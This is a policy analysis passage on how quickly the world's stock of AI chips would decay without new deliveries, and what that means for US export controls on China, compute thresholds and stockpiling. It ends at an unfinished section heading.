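**Reaching a fixed level of capability.** A regulator might worry about any model that matches a particular 2026 model at finding and exploiting software flaws. That threshold stays the same even if competitors train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The chips will be able to do this for as long as they work.

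Developing a model of a given capability takes fewer chips as algorithms improve. If the compute needed keeps falling by a factor of about three each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 515,000 A100s today would take about 19,000 in three years. That is optimistic for an isolated developer, but one that can follow work elsewhere can copy what succeeded and skip many of the experiments. It can also train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

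Distillation also makes it harder to say how much compute a dangerous capability needs. When officials drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, used 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and the amount used predicted the model's abilities fairly well. An Epoch AI article written with Google DeepMind's policy staff finds that the link between pre-training compute and abilities has been weakening as developers rely more on distillation, synthetic data and later stages of training.

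An owner of old chips may not need to train a model, because they could run an existing open-weight one. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Running such a model takes hardware much closer in scale to two old servers than to half a million chips.

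## How fast would the world's stock shrink if new chips stopped arriving?

Old chips can still run strong models and train weaker ones, so it matters how long they would last without replacements. Suppose every manufacturer stopped delivering AI chips on the same day. Nobody expects that, but assuming it leaves only losses in the stock equation, which shows how much decay alone could shrink the stock.

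### How many chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Probably 12 to 16 million of these were running, because buyers seem to take a quarter or two to install what they receive. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's AI computing power has since grown 2.6 times in a year. If that pace holds throughout 2026, the total will reach about 50 million by the end of the year. JPMorgan's figure of 16.3 million new AI chips for 2026 is consistent with this total if the average new chip is nearly twice as fast as an H100.

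These totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing products, uses the company's earnings statements to divide that revenue among chip models, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For example, if H100s brought in $28 billion at $28,000 each, Nvidia sold a million of them. For Google's TPUs, the institute starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates the price by adding Broadcom's margin to an estimated production cost. The Amazon figures rely on one company disclosure and on what outsiders know about Amazon's largest data centres. The Huawei figures combine analysts' estimates.

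The Nvidia method has passed one fairly good test. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was 15% too low for Blackwell but only 2% too low for the two together. The estimates for other manufacturers are less certain, and most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two. When a stock doubles every nine months, a factor of two in its size is equivalent to only nine months' uncertainty about when it reached a given size.

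The nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI's October 2026 finding that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly six times a year in 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT had just taken off. A January 2026 estimate, based on a single trend fitted to all the data since 2022, was 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The 2.5 figure is a better guide to the present because it leaves out the 2023 surge.

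Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs are evidence against a slowdown. They doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what all manufacturers together had sold by the end of 2025.

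Growth this fast makes the stock very young. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old and only 16% is more than two years old. The actual stock at the end of 2025 was even younger. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025.

### Why failures hardly show while sales are growing

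In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much of Nvidia's computing power was still in operation, this time subtracting dead chips. It assumed that chips live five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. It chose five as the approximate geometric mean of two figures, about three years from Titan and about nine from Meta's Llama 3 cluster. Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on a chip's lifespan, since many of the failures didn't kill the chip.

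The assumed average chip life made little difference to the results. The operating total was about 4 million H100-equivalents and had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. Assuming an average life of nine years instead gave the same rounded total, and assuming three years lowered it to about 3 million. The growth rate remained 2.3 in both cases.

Few of the AI chips ever bought have died, because most were bought recently. If every chip lasted exactly five years, only those bought more than five years ago would be dead. With sales growing 2.3-fold each year, those would make up 1/2.3^5, or 1.6%, of all chips ever bought. Some chips die early, which raises the share to about 3%. If the average life were three years, the share would be about 16%.

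Epoch AI therefore has good reason to call depreciation negligible in its sales totals, but only while sales are growing. If deliveries stopped, the same five-year lifespan would mean losing most of the stock within five years.

### Constant attrition

The simplest model assumes that the same share of the stock fails every year. The last column of this table shows how long the losses would take to undo one year of growth at the current pace.

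| Annual loss | Where the rate comes from | Half-life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time to undo one year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Towards the low end of the field data | 69 years | 95% | 90% | 91 years |
| 4% | Titan as a whole | 17 years | 82% | 66% | 22 years |
| 9% | Meta's interruptions, treated as deaths | 7.3 years | 62% | 39% | 10 years |
| 30% | *GATE* | 1.9 years | 17% | 3% | 2.6 years |

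At the best guess of a 2% loss each year, the world's stock would take 34 years to halve. Even at 9%, which is almost certainly too high, a decade of losses would only take the world back to the computing power it had one year before new chips stopped arriving.

The number of chips in operation would rise at first. If deliveries had stopped at the end of 2025, buyers would still have had 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents to install. At the lower figure, 16 million were running and 4 million were waiting. With losses of 2% a year, the running stock would have climbed towards 20 million and then taken about eleven years to fall back to 16 million.

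### Where 30% a year comes from

The 30% annual rate in *GATE* counts lost economic value as well as physical losses. If it covered physical losses alone, the estimate of how fast the stock would shrink would be very different. As a measure of lost value, 30% was reasonable until late 2025. Epoch AI's Nvidia estimate uses the same rate for GPU prices, because A100s and H100s seemed to sell for about half their original price two years after release (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). H100 rental prices fell by 24 to 35% a year over a similar period.

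The rate also appears to have a physical source, which is Titan. Epoch AI quotes a mean time between failures of 2.9 years for Titan's GPUs. If that were a GPU's life expectancy and the failure rate were constant, the annual loss would be

1 − e^(−1/2.9) ≈ 29%

But Titan's record rules out that reading. If 30% of its older GPUs had failed each year, roughly 73% would have failed in total, but only 22% did. The gap is even larger for Delta, where the same rate implies about 260 failed A100s and the operators replaced four.

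*GATE*'s exaggerated attrition rate of 30% a year is tolerable while the stock is growing. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, 72% of all chips ever sold still work at that rate, compared with 98% at a rate of 2%. But five years after new chips stop arriving, 17% of the stock would remain at the 30% rate and 90% at the 2% rate. Using *GATE*'s rate to predict the effect of a halt would therefore underestimate the surviving stock by a factor of five.

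### If every chip died at five

The opposite extreme from constant attrition is a chip that works perfectly for exactly five years and then dies. After *t* years without deliveries, the survivors are the chips that were less than 5 − t years old at the halt. If the stock had been growing 2.5 times a year, their share is

(1 − 2.5^−(5 − t)) / (1 − 2.5^−5)

After four years, only the chips bought in the final year before the halt still work, and after five years none do. Purchases in that final year were so large that the chips remaining after four years make up 61% (0.60 / 0.99) of the original stock.

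The next table compares this with two other models in which chips also last five years on average. One has a constant failure rate of about 18% a year. The other uses the spread of lifetimes that Epoch AI assumed for Nvidia's chips.

| Years after the halt | Constant failure rate | Lifetimes spread around five years | Every chip dies at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 88% | 95% |
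| 3 | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| 4 | 45% | 51% | 61% |
| 5 | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 1% | 0% |

So the average lifespan is not enough to predict how quickly the stock would shrink after a halt. After two years, the stock might have lost a third of its chips, or only a twentieth. Early measurements would also be misleading. If every chip failed at five years old, an inspector would find losses of about 3% a year over the first two years of the halt and might project a half-life of 25 years, but all the chips would be gone three years later.

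The stock would shrink slowly at first only if most of its chips were new. If sales had been flat for the five years before the halt, the chips' ages would be spread evenly, and only 20% of them would remain four years after the halt, instead of 61%. A halt would therefore reduce the stock sooner after a long slump in sales than during a boom.

Five years is too short for a hard limit on chip life, since many older chips still work. A more plausible assumption is that 2% of chips fail each year until they are ten years old, when the rest wear out. In that case, 90% of the stock would remain after five years, about half after nine, and none after ten. Real chips would wear out more gradually, and the ten-year limit is a guess.

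None of these models accounts for a defect shared by many chips, and the world's stock contains few designs. By the end of 2025 the B300 alone made up most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Most of the failures caused by Titan's bad resistor happened when the GPUs were about three and a half years old. A similar flaw in the B300 could remove a large part of the world's computing power within a year or two, after a long period of seemingly trivial losses.

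### Repair, spares and lighter use

Owners who couldn't order replacements would mostly do things that make their chips last longer. There is no field data on how a large AI fleet holds up under such conditions, so estimates of how much longer the chips would last rely largely on arithmetic and guesswork.

Repair would reduce losses most directly. If technicians could save half of the chips that operators now discard, an annual loss rate of 4% would fall to 2% and the half-life would double to 34 years. But they often couldn't fix faulty memory, because the factory builds the memory and the processor into a single package.

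Moving chips between machines could matter even more. With losses of 2% a year, 10% of chips would be dead after five years, but they would be scattered, so only about 45% of eight-chip servers would still have all eight working. Technicians could bring the number of complete servers back up to about 90% of the original by using working chips from some incomplete servers to fill gaps in others. Hardly any of the 72-GPU racks would be complete after five years. It is unclear how easily a repair shop could rebuild them, though a rack with a few dead GPUs would still have some use.

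An owner could also switch some chips off and store them as spares. The resistor defect in Titan's GPUs developed only when current flowed, so stored GPUs would have avoided it, though other parts may age in storage.

Lighter use preserves chips but gives up a lot of computation. Suppose that failures are proportional to hours of use and that a fleet running nonstop loses 4% of its chips a year. After ten years, 66% of the chips would be left, and the fleet would have delivered as much computation as it could in 8.2 years of nonstop use without failures. If it ran half the time, 82% of the chips would be left, but it would have delivered only 4.5 years' worth of computation, a loss of nearly half. Better cooling, which probably explains much of the gap between the best and worst positions on Titan, preserves chips with much less loss of output.

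### One owner stops and the rest of the world continues

Now suppose that only one owner stops receiving chips while everyone else carries on buying. If the world total grows by a factor G each year and the owner loses a share *a* of its chips, its share of the total changes by a factor of (1 − a)/G a year. It halves in

ln 2 / (ln G − ln(1 − a)) years

| World growth per year | No failures | 2% lost a year | 9% lost a year |
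|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 19.5 months | 16.6 months |
| 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 8.9 months | 8.2 months |
| 4.6 times | 5.5 months | 5.4 months | 5.1 months |

At the current growth of 2.5 times a year, the owner's share halves in about nine months if no chips fail and in about eight if 9% fail each year. Even at that exaggerated failure rate, other people's purchases cause more than 90% of the decline. After three years, the share falls to a sixteenth of its original size without failures, or a twenty-first with them.

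According to Epoch AI's data, the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, provided 82% of the computing power of all Nvidia chips in operation in the second quarter of 2023 and 21% at the end of 2024. Its share halved about every nine months, mainly because newer chips were added. The computing power of the Ampere chips fell by only 7% over those 18 months.

The bottom row of the table uses Li's figure for growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. An owner of old hardware falls behind even faster by this measure than by computing power. But the figure covers only one year, and a new generation of racks may have made it unusually high.

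All three rows assume that growth continues at a steady percentage. If sales instead stayed at their current level, the world total would take about 13 months to double and another 26 months to double again. The isolated owner's share would still shrink, but more slowly each year. Epoch AI warns that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising at its recent pace after 2026.

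### Attrition against better algorithms

Neither a chip count nor a share of the world total shows what a stock can do, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. A simple way to combine the two effects is to multiply the number of working chips by their algorithmic efficiency. The result, often called effective compute, grows each year by a factor of

(1 − a) × A

where A is the yearly gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's estimate is that efficiency roughly triples each year. If 9% of the chips fail, a frozen stock's effective capacity still grows by 0.91 × 3, or 2.7 times a year.

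Estimates of A vary widely. The lowest estimate among the studies behind *GATE* implies a gain of about 1.7 times a year. The *Compute & Hardware* page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives a doubling time of 8 months (95% range: 5 to 14 months), which is a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 2% of chips lost a year | 9% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
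| 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 times | 2.9 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 5.3 times | 5.2 times | 4.8 times | 3.7 times |

Effective capacity grows in every cell. It would shrink only if efficiency took longer to double than the stock took to halve, so the half-lives in the first table are also the break-even points. Efficiency would have to take more than 7.3 years to double at 9% attrition, or more than 34 years at 2%, for effective capacity to shrink.

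People making this argument sometimes cite a much faster trend, Epoch AI's finding that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. But prices fall partly because of newer chips and competition between sellers. The owner of a frozen stock would get no newer chips, so the price trend overstates what they would gain.

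### When this calculation misleads

The biggest weakness is that A may depend on a growing supply of chips for experiments, which a halt would end. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. Because compute and efficiency have grown together, past data can't show how much efficiency gains would slow without new chips. If those gains require ever more compute, they would eventually stop after a halt, and effective capacity would then decline along with the chips.

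That extreme seems unlikely. Epoch AI points out that companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. They could also give research a larger share. The five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used much of that to serve customers. Researchers could therefore keep getting more chips for some years after a halt if their backers were willing to outbid other users.

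Progress could also slow a great deal before effective capacity started to fall. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles every seven and a half months. With 9% annual attrition, that pace would have to become almost twelve times slower before capacity fell, and with 2% attrition, more than fifty times slower. If a halt in new chips cut the pace in half, efficiency would still grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, easily offsetting any failure rate in the field data.

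The calculation also applies one efficiency figure to every job. *GATE* makes the same simplification and lists it as a limitation, since improvements may be worth more at some scales of computation than at others. A method that saves a lot of computation in the largest training runs may do little for an owner who can only manage small ones. Effective compute also leaves out the data available for training, which matter too. The figure of 2.7 times a year is more credible for reproducing what developers have already achieved than for pushing the frontier further.

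Finally, efficiency gains cannot help once the hardware is gone. In the model where every chip fails at five years, if efficiency tripled each year, effective capacity would peak about four years and four months after the halt, at more than fifty times its starting level, with fewer than half the chips still working. It would fall to zero eight months later, when the last chips failed.

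## Does decay make export controls stronger over time?

China is the closest real example of the isolated owner in those calculations, though it is far from isolated. The United States bans some chip sales to China, licenses others and often changes the rules. Chinese companies also buy chips made in China and rent chips abroad. Decay can strengthen the controls only if these other sources don't make up for the chips the controls keep out.

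### The rules in December 2026

The controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act, which largely lets the executive branch choose which products to restrict. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, and exporters need a licence from it to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS reviews applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case, while Blackwell chips remain barred.

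The export limit has changed more with politics than with technology. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 the administration opened the way for sales of the much faster H200, on which it charges a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

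Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show requests to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, of which BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

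Part of the reason is that Beijing requires its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

In November BIS extended the controls to rented chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption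 for qualifying American buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

Congress has not yet passed a law aimed specifically at these sales, but it is close to doing so. In July senators put three bills into the annual defence bill, over Beijing's objections, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December they gained the support of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their contents:

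- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines for making chips, and give allied countries 150 days to bring in matching controls.

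### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's stock of AI chips are poor. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters placed about 15% of their computing power in China and 75% in the United States. But the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and most of the computing power now running is newer than the survey. China's share has probably fallen since then, because American companies have bought so much of the new hardware.

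The examples below assume that China has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the roughly 50 million that the world should have at the end of 2026. The 2.5 million is a round number to keep the arithmetic simple, and China's true total could easily be half or double that.

| Source of supply | Available figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s and similar chips | Over 879,000 approved by May 2026 | Deliveries, which were "minimal" by July |
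| Less advanced Nvidia chips | $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter | How many of the chips were for AI |
| Chinese-made chips | At most 200,000 from Huawei in 2025, by Kessler's estimate that June | Growth since then, and other makers |
| Chips rented abroad | No reliable total | Nearly everything |
| Diverted chips | About 140,000 in 2024, by a CNAS estimate | A range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

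The $2.4 billion figure comes from Faisal, who also reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. If so, most of the approved chips may never arrive. Kessler's Huawei figure was low even at the time, and James says Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. Their dominance doesn't show that they are as good as Nvidia's, since both governments were limiting the competition.

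Even the full 879,000 chips would add little to the world's computing capacity. If all of them were H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, they would equal about eleven days of the world's average additions in 2026. But they would increase a Chinese stock of 2.5 million by 35%.

### Why chips are hard to stockpile

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives the clearest version of the argument that export controls grow stronger over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries that make advanced chips would sell them in quantity only to countries that follow agreed safety rules. A country that broke the rules would lose access but could regain it by complying.

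Export controls work only if buyers can't stockpile chips and then ignore the rules. Belfield thinks they can't, because chips improve so fast that earlier generations become outdated within years or even months. A company that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying, so whoever controls the supply of new chips keeps leverage over that company.

How well that reasoning works depends on what the buyer wants the stockpile for. Suppose an owner needs a certain amount of computing power and expects to be cut off for t years. If it wants the same *number of working chips* at the end, it must start with

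target / (1 − a)^t

where *a* is the attrition rate. If it wants the same *share of the world total*, and the total grows by a factor G each year, it must start with

target × (G / (1 − a))^t

With losses of 2% a year and growth of 2.5 times, an owner with a target of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need the following.

| Length of cut-off | Chips needed to keep 100,000 working | Chips needed to keep the same world share |
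|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 102,000 | 255,000 |
| 3 years | 106,000 | 1.7 million |
| 5 years | 111,000 | 10.8 million |

The right-hand column supports Belfield, because each extra year of independence multiplies the cost by about two and a half, and hardly anyone could afford five years. The middle column doesn't support him at all, because an owner who only wants to keep doing what it does today needs just an ordinary stock of spares, 11% more chips, to last five years.

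Belfield compares AI training to uranium enrichment, and the comparison has an implication he doesn't spell out. A country with enough chips to train a dangerous model can still train one when its rivals get more chips, just as a country with enough enriched uranium for a bomb can still build one when its rivals enrich more.

### How soon a cut-off buyer would fall behind in training

A country's total stock doesn't tell us how large a model it can train, because the chips belong to many owners and sit in many places. Start with the extreme case in which China could connect all 2.5 million H100-equivalents and run them for nine months at 40% of their rated speed:

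2.5×10^6 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 2.37×10^7 ≈ 2.3×10^28 FLOP

That is about 47 times the size of Grok 4's run. If the largest runs grow by a factor of four to five a year, they will reach that size about two and a half years after Grok 4's release. A single developer with a tenth of the chips could manage a run 4.7 times the size of Grok 4's. That is about one year's growth, and a year has already passed since Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

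The premise that a cut-off buyer soon falls behind looks right for a company but somewhat too strong for a state. A government that forced its companies to pool their chips could delay falling behind by about a year and a half for every tenfold increase in concentration. To do this, it would have to shut down most other uses of AI and make different chip designs work together over long distances. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, would weaken the case for his scheme.

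He also thinks a run of 2×10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. At the same speed and duration as above, it would take about 21 million H100-equivalents, more than eight times the assumed Chinese stock. If investors lost patience and frontier runs stopped growing well short of that size, the controls would strengthen much less over time.

### Other ways to get computing power

The argument so far assumes that the buyer gets no new computing power once the controls take effect. Four things undermine that assumption, and how much they matter depends heavily on whether the aim is to keep a lead or to reduce what China can do.

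Owners who can't replace their chips keep using them for longer, so losses should be close to the physical failure rate of about 2% a year. For a stock of 2.5 million H100-equivalents, that means losing about 50,000 a year.

Chinese factories could easily replace those losses. If Huawei's 200,000 chips from 2025 were each only half as fast as an H100, they would replace the losses twice over. Diverted chips could also be enough, since CNAS' central estimate for 2024 is almost three times the annual loss, if the chips were about as fast as an H100. Nvidia's legal sales of weaker chips are probably enough too. If even 25% of the $2.4 billion went on AI chips, and sales continued at that pace, the supply would fall short of 50,000 H100-equivalents a year only if buyers paid more than $48,000 for each. The H20's price per H100-equivalent may be close to that or higher, because the H20 is less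 than a sixth as fast as an H100.

To hold its 5% share of the world total for one year, China would have to add about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, about 76 times what it needs to replace failures. All the known supplies combined fall far short of that, although the figures for domestic production are old and could be far too low.

Renting avoids the problem of ageing chips altogether. A tenant doesn't own a stock that falls behind, because the landlord buys the new chips. This is why an export control that covered only physical shipments was losing force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".)

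The rule relies on a mechanism much like Belfield's. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions" (quoted by Morrison Foerster). Its existing chips will keep working, but an operator in a competitive market can't go long without new ones. That makes it much more vulnerable to this threat than a government that wants a fixed amount of computing power and doesn't care about profit.

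More efficient models are the last obstacle, and the one on which critics of the controls put most weight.

### The Chatham House critique

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that hardware controls will largely fail to slow China down. It calls the policy outdated for three reasons. Smuggling through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore is widespread and growing. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and better ways of running them, which need less computing power. And countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

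Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used careful memory management and synthetic data to release a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 despite controls meant to keep Huawei out of 5G.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered much of this in a January 2025 defense of the controls, when DeepSeek first caused alarm. He argued that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with the industry's normal cost trend, and that companies spend such savings on training better models, so the number of chips still decides who leads. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he has an interest in the policy, but readers can check his point about savings with simple arithmetic.

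Suppose both sides become A times more efficient each year, while one side's stock is frozen and the other's grows by a factor G. The ratio of their effective compute changes each year by

((1 − a) × A) / (G × A) = (1 − a) / G

Gains in algorithmic efficiency cancel out if both sides improve at the same rate. To keep up, the frozen side would need a yearly growth factor about 2.55 times its rival's. If the rival's efficiency tripled each year, the frozen side's would have to grow more than sevenfold. A follower may improve faster for a while, because it can copy published methods and learn from a leader's outputs, but it seems unlikely to sustain that margin for long, especially with fewer chips for experiments.

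So efficiency is a weak objection to export controls if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but a strong one if the aim is to stop China from building a particular kind of system. In the second case, every gain in efficiency brings China closer to building that system, however much its rivals also progress.

Export controls also limit the chips needed for wide use of AI. A small model may be enough for most office work, but serving hundreds of millions of people takes many chips. Chatham House itself accepts that Chinese companies have less computing power because of the controls.

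Its evidence on smuggling is fairly thin because it relies on unspecified reports. In 2024, Belfield thought that diversion was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or decades away. Neither view has fully held up. Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that computers containing its chips reach China illegally, and Chinese chips have taken over much of their home market. But nothing suggests that smuggled and domestic chips together are increasing China's computing power at anything close to the global rate.

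### What one sale is worth

If a permitted sale raises a country's stock from S to S + D, its value in the race can be expressed as time. It is the time that steady growth would have taken to produce the same increase:

time gained = ln(1 + D/S) / ln G

| H200s delivered | Increase in a stock of 2.5 million | Time gained at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4% | 16 days |
| 879,000 | 35% | 4 months |
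| 3.4 million | 136% | 11 months |

The rows cover one large company's allowance, everything BIS approved, and everything sellers requested, treating all the chips as H200s. Even the largest sale gains China less than a year, and growth in the world's computing capacity then erodes that gain, as it does with any stock of chips. The effect can be larger for a single company. A company that already had 100,000 H100-equivalents would double its capacity with an allowance of the same size, and gain nine months.

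But the chips would keep working after nine months. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H200s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 146 days. If 2% of them failed each year, the survivors could do it in about 179 days ten years later, even without any improvement in algorithms. So, barring a shared defect or early wear, a sale that transfers sixteen days of progress in a race also gives the buyer the ability to train a model on that scale for at least a decade.

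DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had made for China. The US had banned further H800 sales in October 2023, too late to affect the chips DeepSeek used. By 2026 Chatham House was citing the company as evidence that controls don't work, but DeepSeek's case seems to be at least equally good evidence that early sales have lasting effects.

### Chips or the machines that make them

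Chipmaking equipment adds computing power every year after it is delivered, while a sale of chips adds it all at once. Suppose a set of machines lets a Chinese factory make 100,000 more H100-equivalents a year for ten years. With losses of 2% a year, about 915,000 of them would still be working at the end of the decade, compared with 82,000 from a one-off sale of 100,000 chips.

The factory, however, would need almost nine years to make as many chips as BIS approved in six months. Someone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive might reasonably worry more about the H200s, but over decades the machines should be the greater concern. If the world total more than doubled every year, a steady output of 100,000 chips a year would barely slow the fall in China's share. The greater danger to the controls is that the factory's output would grow as engineers improved the chip designs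 and got more usable chips from each wafer.

Equipment also gives its seller leverage that chips don't. A running chip needs very little from its manufacturer, but a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, needs spare parts and visits from trained engineers. Cutting off service would therefore make a factory decay far faster than a data centre. The MATCH Act would originally have banned servicing restricted tools in China, but Faisal reports that negotiators softened it, so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission instead.

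A control on servicing chipmaking machines only works if the allies go along, and it is expensive for them. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Chatham House warns that Washington's frequent reversals make it difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. This concern is reasonable, since the H20 ban lasted three months and a control on servicing has to last for years before the machines wear out.

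Export controls may also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. When Nvidia's best products are unavailable, Chinese companies have to buy from local suppliers, who can then spend the money on better designs. Beijing seems to want this, since it held back H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. It has chosen to go without some computing power now in the hope of depending less on American chips later. Belfield's argument assumes that the buyer cares most about staying competitive from year to year, which may not be true of the Chinese government.

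### How a fixed threshold ages

Export rules use numerical thresholds to define the chips and services they cover, and progress changes what those thresholds mean. The American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

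One long-standing threshold is 4,800 TPP per chip, which in 2022 was just below the performance of the A100, then two years old. The November rule sets another threshold, 12 million TPP, for the total computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to companies from the listed countries.

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 line | Chips that fit under 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
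| A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 333 |

A fixed threshold becomes stricter each year relative to the frontier. The chips that China can buy freely stay at the same speed while everyone else's get faster. The 12 million TPP allowance is already about a thousandth of the computing power in the largest AI data centre of May 2026, and will soon be a much smaller fraction. That suits a government that wants to keep its lead, but the rule will also apply to more and more ordinary business, because a customer whose needs grow with the industry's will eventually cross the threshold.

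As algorithms improve, an unchanged threshold becomes looser relative to a fixed danger. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours to train on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. A tenant renting 758 such chips, just within the threshold, could repeat that run in about 153 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training an equally good model would take 51 days after one year and 17 days after two. To keep the training time at 153 days, BIS would have to cut its threshold to 4 million TPP after one year and 1.3 million after two. The lower threshold equals only 84 H100s, and policing rentals of that size worldwide would be very difficult.

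A threshold can also be set on the wrong measure. The H20 is well below the 4,800 threshold, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which made it a good chip for inference just as inference was becoming more important. Nvidia had earlier slowed the links on the H800 because the first version of the rule limited link speed, and both times it built the best product the wording allowed.

For these reasons, rules with fixed numbers need regular reviews. Belfield notes that governments meant their compute thresholds for domestic regulation to rise over time, so that they would apply only to a few frontier systems. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold in particular. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months, which would force officials to revisit it as newer chips arrived.

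A review can't settle what the threshold is for, though. Companies that want less paperwork will ask BIS to raise it, and the falling cost of a dangerous model is a reason to lower it. BIS could justify either change if its only stated goal is to protect national security.

### Keeping a lead

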